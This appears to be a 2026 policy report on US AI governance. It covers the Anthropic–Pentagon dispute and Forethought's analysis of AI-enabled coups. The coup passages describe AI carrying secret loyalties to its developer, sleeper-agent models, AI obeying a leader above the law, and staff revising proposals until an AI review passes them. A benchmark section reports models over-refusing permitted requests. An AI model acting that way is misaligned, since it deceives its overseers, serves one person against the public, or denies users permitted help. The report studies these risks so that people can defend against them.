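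Fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024, when the White House called the commitments "cornerstones" of responsible innovation. Trump did not need to revoke them, because nothing obliged him to check whether the companies were keeping them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the new accord legal force. If it did so by executive order, the next president could undo that with another order.

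### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

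Ferguson's membership shows how far the FTC has moved toward presidential control. Biden's 2023 order did not bind the commission, but three years later its chairman sat on a presidential task force. Since *Slaughter*, Trump can dismiss Ferguson at will, as he can the other three members, so none of them could refuse the president and expect to stay.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. By then the Force is supposed to assess AI's risks and opportunities, examine existing laws and recommend how to respond to threats, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has commissioned a report from the president's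 science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Yet the same week its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would restore a little of what Order 14110 required, in a different form and without the order's legal basis. Clayton has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws, along with the Justice Department, can deal with harm from AI.

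Trump's comparison of the Super Intelligence Force to the Space Force, which he said was its model, is misleading because a later president could abolish the new body more easily. Congress established the Space Force as a military branch by statute in December 2019, during Trump's first term, and it continued under Biden with its own budget and thousands of personnel. The Super Intelligence Force consists of officials with other full-time jobs, and no statute requires a later president to keep it.

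### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, created by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November, according to the National Law Review. The attorney general or his designees lead it, with representatives of the FBI and other parts of the department. It organises criminal and civil cases about AI, recommends priorities, writes guidance for prosecutors and serves as the department's link to the Force. It has also absorbed an AI task force that the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

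If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. The rule could prevent offices in different cities from investigating the same company without knowing it, and an honest attorney general could use it to make enforcement more consistent. But it also gives political appointees early notice of cases against companies that the president likes or dislikes, and the National Law Review points out that it gives defence lawyers another office where they can argue for their clients.

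### Who could cancel each instrument

The table leaves out court challenges, which could delay some of these decisions.

| Instrument | Who could cancel it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | Any later president | Within a day, as Trump did |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) | Any later president | Within a day, though Trump waited 16 months |
| The June 2026 order and memorandum | Trump or any later president | Within a day |
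| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The commerce secretary, or the president through him | Days for a new mission, longer to close it |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Ministers | Days to decide, months to move the staff |
| White House accord | Each company for itself; the president for the government | At once |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Within a day |
| Justice Department task force | The attorney general, or the president through him | Within a day |
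| AI Initiative Act (2021) | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses without him | Usually months or years |

The Act is the only American instrument that cannot end without the agreement of someone outside the executive and the companies. It also imposes the lightest obligations.

### After the midterms

The Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The new Congress will take office in January, about five weeks before the Force's deadline. Trump has vowed to veto bills from a Democratic Congress. Based on the seat counts given earlier, Democrats would need about 32 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

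They could attach AI rules to a defence bill that Republicans also want. This worked in 2021, when large majorities from both parties overrode the president's veto. But AI was a minor part of that bill, and a provision limiting the president's own use of AI would attract much more opposition.

Congress can investigate without the president's consent, and the Force's membership makes this easier. All four of its leaders hold posts that required Senate approval, and they run or help run agencies that depend on Congress for money. Committees can call them to testify and penalize them if they refuse. Sacks, the first to hold the informal title of AI czar, was a White House adviser, and presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot compel their close advisers to appear.

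Congress could use such hearings to ask for the classified annex that Trump ordered for his June memorandum. The annex was due in early September. Congress could also ask whether the companies met their December and January deadlines. It could not keep the accord or the Force going if Trump lost interest in them. A new president will not have to decide what to do with either until January 2029, unless Trump leaves office early.

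## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to a government can write limits on how the AI is used into the contract. Anthropic did this with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 the department told Anthropic to drop its last two limits, and Anthropic refused. The government's response led to two lawsuits, and so far each side has won one.

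The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The two sides accepted most of the facts in the order but interpreted them differently.

### The contract and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared the company to support top secret projects after vetting it for 18 months.

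Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by telling officials in a memorandum to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

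Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later joined the Super Intelligence Force. Lin found the private talks consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### A promise without a lock

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the two restrictions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude Gov to do, or alter or switch off a model after delivering it. It would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. It could then have sued or refused to supply newer models, but the department would still have had a working copy of the old one. Unlike the coded locks on nuclear weapons, the restrictions depended on the department keeping its promise.

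A new president can reopen a contract's terms or stop buying, but these restrictions stayed in place after the change of president in January 2025. The administration that later threatened them had itself signed the July agreement.

The department could also buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had "never raised" its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Lin's order does not set out the terms of that deal, but it quotes an internal message in which Amodei described the deal's supposed "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei was speaking as a rival, and Anthropic apologised for the message after it leaked. Hegseth's January memorandum is better evidence of the terms, because it required any company signing a new AI contract to accept any lawful use unless the department made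 an exception. A company could presumably have accepted that clause and still negotiated technical safeguards.

One company's refusal restrains the Pentagon only if its rivals also refuse, or if its model is so much better that officials would rather accept the company's limits than switch.

### From an ultimatum to a designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

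These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it. Hegseth did not use the Act, so no court has had to decide whether it could override a supplier's terms in this way. If it could, a contractual limit would last only until the government chose to compel the supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic described the designation as a label "never before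 applied to an American company".

Other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office, obeyed within days by cutting off Claude. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress meant to be independent of the president, refused a request to use Claude. The Federal Reserve apparently took no part, but neither did the National Endowment for the Arts, so this is weak evidence about the value of legal independence.

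Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk assessment, on Monday 2 March, one working day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. One is section 3252 of Title 10, which lets a defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The other, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers similar risks from "any person".

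| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and makes the block permanent |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

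Lin decided that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in a "hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

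Officials had also skipped safeguards that might have slowed Hegseth down. Nothing in the record showed that they had considered a milder measure, such as ending the contract. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to stop buying Claude.

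The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. In April it weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 Act does not require hostile intent, so Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's reported statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

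Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same incidents. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in the operation, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

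The courts also differed over Anthropic's technical control of Claude. Michael's assessment warned that the company might disable or alter Claude mid-battle. Anthropic's evidence showed that it could not, and the government dropped the claim. The appeals judges still found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In her view, Anthropic differed from other developers in that officials no longer trusted it.

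The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they apply different statutes. The appeals judges did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act also required malicious intent. The courts disagree mainly about the government's motive. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The majority also excused the department's failure to follow the Act's procedures as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

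For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, a much narrower penalty than the one Hegseth announced. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from defence work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they can keep using Claude in other work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.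 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth holds that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not add rules of its own. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A military with five AI suppliers might have to follow five private codes of conduct, any of which could change when a company got a new chief executive. Somebody also has to interpret such rules, perhaps during an attack. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when a military mission depends on the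 supplier.

This resembles the democratic objection to Schlesinger's and Milley's reported interventions over nuclear orders. But Anthropic's limits were in writing, the department had accepted them, and it could buy a different model.

Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military, and says its exceptions covered two broad kinds of use, not particular missions. It had a different reason for each. It objected to autonomous weapons because it considered today's models too unreliable to make lethal decisions. It says it offered to work with the department on research to improve them, but the department declined. A manufacturer is well placed to judge its own product's reliability, but the department can also test it, and the argument should weaken as models improve.

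Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Officials can lawfully hold far more information about Americans than they have staff to read, and this shortage of staff has protected people's privacy even where the law did not. An AI system that could read it all would remove that protection without breaking any law.

An "any lawful use" clause also lets the executive decide what is lawful, at least until a case reaches a court. In 2001 a single Justice Department lawyer wrote the opinions used to justify the NSA's secret wiretapping. Presidents can change many of the rules too, as Trump did in June 2026 when he rescinded Biden's limits on the government's own use of AI. The clause can therefore permit more under the next president even if the contract stays the same. This is the best argument for Anthropic's position as far as leadership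 risk is concerned.

However, it is a better argument for a new law than for private restrictions. A law on AI surveillance would bind the department whichever company's model it used, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it responsible. Anthropic's terms covered only its own products, and the company alone could decide to drop them. The department's principle is a good reason to end a contract whose terms it dislikes, but a much weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other contractors' work, especially since Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

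Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A think tank aligned with Trump supports the Pentagon and cites Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous frontier AI could be (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

### What the refusal achieved

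The refusal kept the department from gaining a contractual right to use Claude for either purpose. It is less clear whether the refusal prevented either use. Lin's order describes no plan for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic could not have detected a secret breach. The department could also have used another company's model.

Anthropic's refusal to remove its restrictions limited the military for about a year at most. Officials demanded that it lift them in autumn 2025, and the department set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end all work involving Anthropic. For much of that time, the department was looking for replacements. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government argued before Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

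Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

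The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the 2018 Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. If the September ruling stands, a company that refuses a contract term may lose that contract and its work for other defence contractors. Many companies will accept the term to avoid that risk, which smaller ones could not easily take.

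Anthropic had some protection because the government wanted its products. In April, soon after Hegseth called the company a security risk, White House officials were discussing how to work with it on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A company with a less useful model would have had less to bargain with. Anthropic's bargaining power still did not prevent the export directive in June.

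The refusal was more effective at informing the public. The phone companies' help to the NSA after 2001 stayed secret for years, but Anthropic's dispute became public within weeks of Hegseth's memorandum, early enough for Congress and voters to respond. Publicity does not bind the department, so it helps only if Congress acts.

Relying on a private company to refuse carries its own leadership risk. Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its restrictions, and a different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from investors, could have given up the last two. No outside body could have prevented this. The public also had no say in which two uses the company resisted.

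A company could strengthen its limits by training a model to refuse certain tasks, since each delivered copy would keep refusing them no matter who ran the company or the government. But Mondaq reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted the way Anthropic trains Claude as a reason to exclude it, because that training could constrain military operations. Under that ruling, the Pentagon has stronger legal grounds to reject a model that refuses orders more reliably.

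## Governments that replace officials and soldiers with AI

A leader who wants to break the law usually needs other people's help, such as soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to cancel the election, and clerks to look up opponents' addresses. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. Three Soviet commanders reportedly agreed in 1991 to keep the coup plotters' orders from the nuclear forces, and in 1974 and 2021 senior American officials reportedly told officers to involve them before carrying out a president's launch order. A leader who gives these people's jobs to AI may not need anyone's cooperation.

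How much officials protect against illegal orders depends on how many of them an order requires and how independently they judge it. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model fill the same posts, they will tend to respond alike, so the chance that all of them comply is close to 95 per cent. Real officials are less independent than this because they watch what their colleagues do, and many dictators have found enough willing helpers. The similarity between copies can also protect against illegal orders, since every copy of a model that reliably refuses them would refuse. With AI, far more depends on how a few developers trained one system and whose orders it puts first.

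### Loyalty and access

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, identifies three conditions that would make one more likely.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In a hurry, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey him.

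The effect of an election depends on whether such a system obeys an office or a particular person. If it obeys whoever is president, the winner takes control of it and also gains a workforce that will not refuse orders. A leader may keep control after losing an election if the system obeys him personally.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are best placed to arrange this. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of models. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to the next, and an army could eventually buy one of these models. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025 Forethought considered the deception in such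 models basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. The danger grows as AI does more of those colleagues' work. A government that buys a model with a secret loyalty takes on a leadership risk that began with private control of AI.

The remaining condition is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and each company's leaders could keep the best systems for themselves. A government can gain exclusive access too. The early access in Trump's order of June 2026 is a mild example. A good reason for it is that officials can use the time to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. Forethought also wants defenders to receive hacking tools first, but with several parties monitoring their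 use.

### Routes for a head of state

The table lists four ways, taken from Forethought, that a head of state could use these conditions. The last column shows who would have the best chance of stopping each one.

| Route | What it requires | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to seize power | Widely used autonomous forces that put his orders first | Whoever writes the rules of command, and any human units |
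| Hacking military AI | Widely used autonomous forces, and much better hacking AI than their defenders have | Defenders with comparable AI |
| Building a private force in secret | AI that can design and manufacture weapons with few workers | Auditors of procurement and factories |
| Dismantling checks from within | Loyal AI in government agencies, or exclusive use of AI for political strategy | Voters, judges, legislators and the remaining officials |

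Seizing power by military force does not require a fully automated army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. With a robot battalion nearby, soldiers could no longer assume that other forces were loyal to those institutions.

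The last route, which involves no soldiers, requires the least new technology. Governments often have legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes, permits and public statements, and prosecute only them. Forethought imagines a head of state who also uses AI to plan his campaigns, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, and then claims emergency powers. Many of these steps would look like ordinary politics or law enforcement at the time.

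AI could also help a ruler stay in power. Strikes hurt a government less if machines can do the strikers' jobs. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is true of some oil states. AI could eventually replace even the allies who helped the ruler, which gives potential allies a good reason to hesitate.

### How capable the AI would have to be

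Forethought's argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the skills useful for seizing power, including weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. If AI uses computation as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, Forethought estimates that a single company could run between one billion and ten billion copies. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

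These are large assumptions, and progress is uneven. In April 2025 Forethought judged that AI was too limited to help much with a coup. Since then AI's hacking ability has improved especially quickly, as the response to Anthropic's Mythos model indicates, while robots are still far from replacing an infantry battalion. It makes more sense to judge each route separately than to ask when "advanced AI" will arrive, because a government could use AI to sort files and pick targets for prosecution long before it could use AI to occupy a capital.

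The argument applies to both democracies and autocracies. It also applies whether there is one leading AI company or several, though Forethought thinks a single dominant project would be considerably more dangerous. Nor does it depend on whether developers can make AI do what they intend. If they can, the AI may do what a usurper intends. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", but its scenarios are illustrations and cannot establish how likely any of these events are.

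### Slow adoption, courts and rival systems

Governments usually adopt technology slowly, and armies have strong reasons to be careful with weapons that might turn on them. The Pentagon's vetting of Anthropic, for example, took 18 months. Forethought replies that competition or war could rush decisions that normally take years. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that society has accepted autonomous agents before anyone could make them safe, contrary to an earlier prediction. But people's willingness to let software book travel or write code is poor evidence that they would accept armed robots. Slow adoption probably protects armies for some years. It protects civilian agencies less, because they can install an AI model on the computers they already have.

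Courts and elections are a better defence before a government automates than afterwards. A judge can block a deployment, but the ruling only works if officials obey it. If an agency's AI ranks the president's instructions above a court's, the ruling will have no effect until someone changes the AI. Courts and elections may also be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while many institutions keep to their old schedules. At that pace, technology would change as much in a four-year presidential term as it does now in forty years. This is a forecast, and courts can sometimes move fast. A federal judge blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued.

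Buying AI from several companies is a much better defence against a disloyal supplier than against a disloyal president. Some people expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check, and Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent developers so that a company with a secret hold over its own systems would control only some of the weapons. But the government can require the same chain of command from every supplier, as Hegseth required the same "any lawful use" clause in every new AI contract, so five companies' models could all defer to the same official. The models might also share weaknesses, particularly if one company's AI had helped to design most of the military's software.

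Rival AI systems are more useful outside the government. Legislators, journalists and opposition parties with good AI of their own could analyse a leader's plans about as well as the leader could make them. Forethought therefore wants developers to widely share AI for strategy and general office work, and to restrict only the more dangerous abilities, such as weapons design.

### Safeguards that a leader could remove

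Forethought's safeguards fall into three groups. Governments and companies would write rules on how officials may use AI, build technical barriers that enforce the rules, and spread access and authority among more people. For autonomous weapons it suggests several specific measures:

- Each human officer commands only a small group of weapons, so a general still has to persuade other people. Alternatively, a large force acts only when several officials approve, and major operations need more approvals than minor ones.
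- Autonomous weapons never fire on people inside their own country, except foreign invaders. Only human troops may deal with a domestic uprising.
- Each weapon has a remote off-switch that works even if its AI does not cooperate.

Independent auditors would guard against secret loyalties by examining models, their training data and their training code. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, which would reveal any later change to its weights. Auditors need to see the training process because a fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone added to the model before the developer recorded the fingerprint.

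Forethought accepts that a leader who wants to seize power could remove many of the safeguards, but gives several reasons for adopting them anyway. One is that some safeguards, such as a company's terms of service, can't be changed without another party's consent. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic has since weakened this argument considerably, because officials could switch to other suppliers instead.

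Forethought also argues that many leaders are opportunists who would abuse a power that was easy to reach but would not fight for it. The history of surveillance supports this. Six presidents in a row took political intelligence that their agencies could easily supply, but most of them would probably not have built a secret police force to get it. Even a removable safeguard may be enough to stop such leaders, because removing it takes effort and attracts attention.

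Finally, politicians who do not know who will hold power next share an interest in limiting that power. This is a good reason to write the rules early, while both main parties think they could lose. A leader who already expects to stay in office permanently does not share this interest.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Some legal scholars want to design AI that will itself refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law. They define these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the idea, an agent should reject an illegal action even when it would serve its principal, the person or body the agent works for.

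*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government gives AI agents any of its power, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. The paper applies the ordinary law of agency to the state. A human employee keeps a personal duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot avoid responsibility for a crime by having someone else commit it. If an AI agent has no such duty, the employer gets the benefits of a subordinate without the risk that the subordinate will object.

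A law-following agent would be firmer than a person in some ways, because it has no career to lose, while Harold Hering lost his. But a government can retrain software. Forethought warns that any further training could produce a model that ignores its original rules, and developers' staff routinely do such training. Anyone with the weights and the necessary skill could therefore remove a model's refusals. The Pentagon might also use the D.C. Circuit's September ruling to exclude a law-following model.

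The idea is still new. O'Keefe and his co-authors call their article "only a first step", and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a discussion among more than forty scholars but does not report that they agreed.

### Who interprets the law

An AI agent that obeys the law has to determine what the law is, and a lawless leader will usually claim to be acting legally. A law-following AI agent at the NSA in 2001 would have had to choose between the Justice Department's opinion that the new wiretapping was lawful and the plain words of the surveillance statute.

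Forethought considers three ways to handle ambiguous cases, and finds each of them dangerous:

| Method | Danger |
|---|---|
| The agent follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule | The authors may have had intentions that nobody else can see |
| The agent predicts what a court or committee would decide | The court or committee could take power, because the AI would always defer to it |
| The agent judges for itself what reading is reasonable | It may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw |

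People's obedience to courts has limits, which protects against the danger of complete deference. If a supreme court baselessly declared itself the government, the army would probably ignore it. Forethought suggests that AI might predict what judges would say if they were sane and acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined. It most firmly recommends testing models on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before relying on them.

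A partial solution is to give agents different rules for different kinds of order. If an order's legality is seriously disputed and its effects would be hard to undo, as with an order to arrest legislators, the agent could wait for a court to rule. If the effects are minor or reversible, it could proceed and report the dispute to an inspector. Waiting would sometimes cause harm in a real emergency, and it would not settle cases in which courts disagree, as the two courts in Anthropic's case did about the government's motives.

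Much existing law also fits AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. It adds that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI does it at enormous speed and scale. The lawful mass surveillance that worried Amodei is an example.

An AI agent that obeys every valid law would also obey bad ones. Nixon's secret nuclear alert in 1969 was legal, and a leader who controls the legislature can make many other abuses legal. After a coup, a law-following agent might enforce the new ruler's decrees against the people resisting him, unless its developers had taught it to recognise an illegitimate government.

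Current models do not seem to make that distinction reliably. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, classified the answers. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 such requests, even though the requests raised no separate safety concern. They discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, so they often refused even when their answers acknowledged the problem. The experiment was about ordinary users, but the same tendency in a government's AI agents would favour whoever writes the rules.

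### Tests of whether models refuse

The most relevant test would give an AI agent a job in a simulated government department and have a superior order it to break the law. The nearest published experiment seems to be *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. *PowerBench* tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with 576 requests about power and 192 control requests that models might refuse for other reasons. The requests covered settings such as government, work and the media, and came from people who were newcomers, established or already dominant.

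| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society, so they gave at least some help with nearly six in ten of the latter. Across all the types of request, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent. Martorell and colleagues also found some sign that models refuse powerful users more often, but only when they pooled the three types of power request.

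These figures do not measure obedience to illegal orders. The requests deliberately named no method, so that a model could not refuse because the method was illegal. Many ways of taking power are proper, such as winning an election or a contract, and a model that refused them all would be useless to a democratic politician. The models also received each request only once, as a single message, with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. An AI agent working for a government would probably reason, use tools and work on a task for hours. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 88 per cent of the 60 they checked.

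*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses requests that are closer to the subject. Its main set, adapted from Andrew Hall's *Dictatorship Eval*, has 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, twelve in each of eight categories, including military coups, election manipulation, surveillance and the suppression of opponents. But it tests whether models' refusals follow the political pattern that theories of authoritarian censorship predict, not whether an agent would disobey a superior.

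A test for government use would also have to divide the illegal project into tasks that look harmless. One agent might compile a list of addresses, another might schedule vehicles, and a third might draft a press release about public order. Each agent could pass a refusal test while together they carried out mass arrests. Forethought recommends that developers log and review activity across many sessions, because some misuse can't be seen in any single session.

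### A successor who learns what passes

Even an honest government that checks its AI carefully may leave behind a review process that a dishonest successor can exploit. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. Officials cannot act directly on an AI system's uncertain output, so they build a review process around it, with fixed criteria, standard reasons and records. Each proposed action either passes or is flagged for further scrutiny. These checks make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also let anyone inside the government test proposals repeatedly against stable criteria.

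Peterson describes a leader who wants to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, he would have to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons. Some would object or talk to the press. If the agency relies on AI review, his staff can submit a draft, see whether it passes, and revise it until it does. The NSA did something similar without AI in 2004, when it resumed bulk collection of internet metadata under a different law.

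The central formula gives the chance, *p*, that an autocratic successor manages to weaken the limits on his power through actions that pass review:

p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + ηxs))

- *x* is scale, the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1.
- *s* is codification, the degree to which the review is standardised and repeatable, also from 0 to 1.
- *μ0* is the baseline risk, which exists even without standardised AI review.
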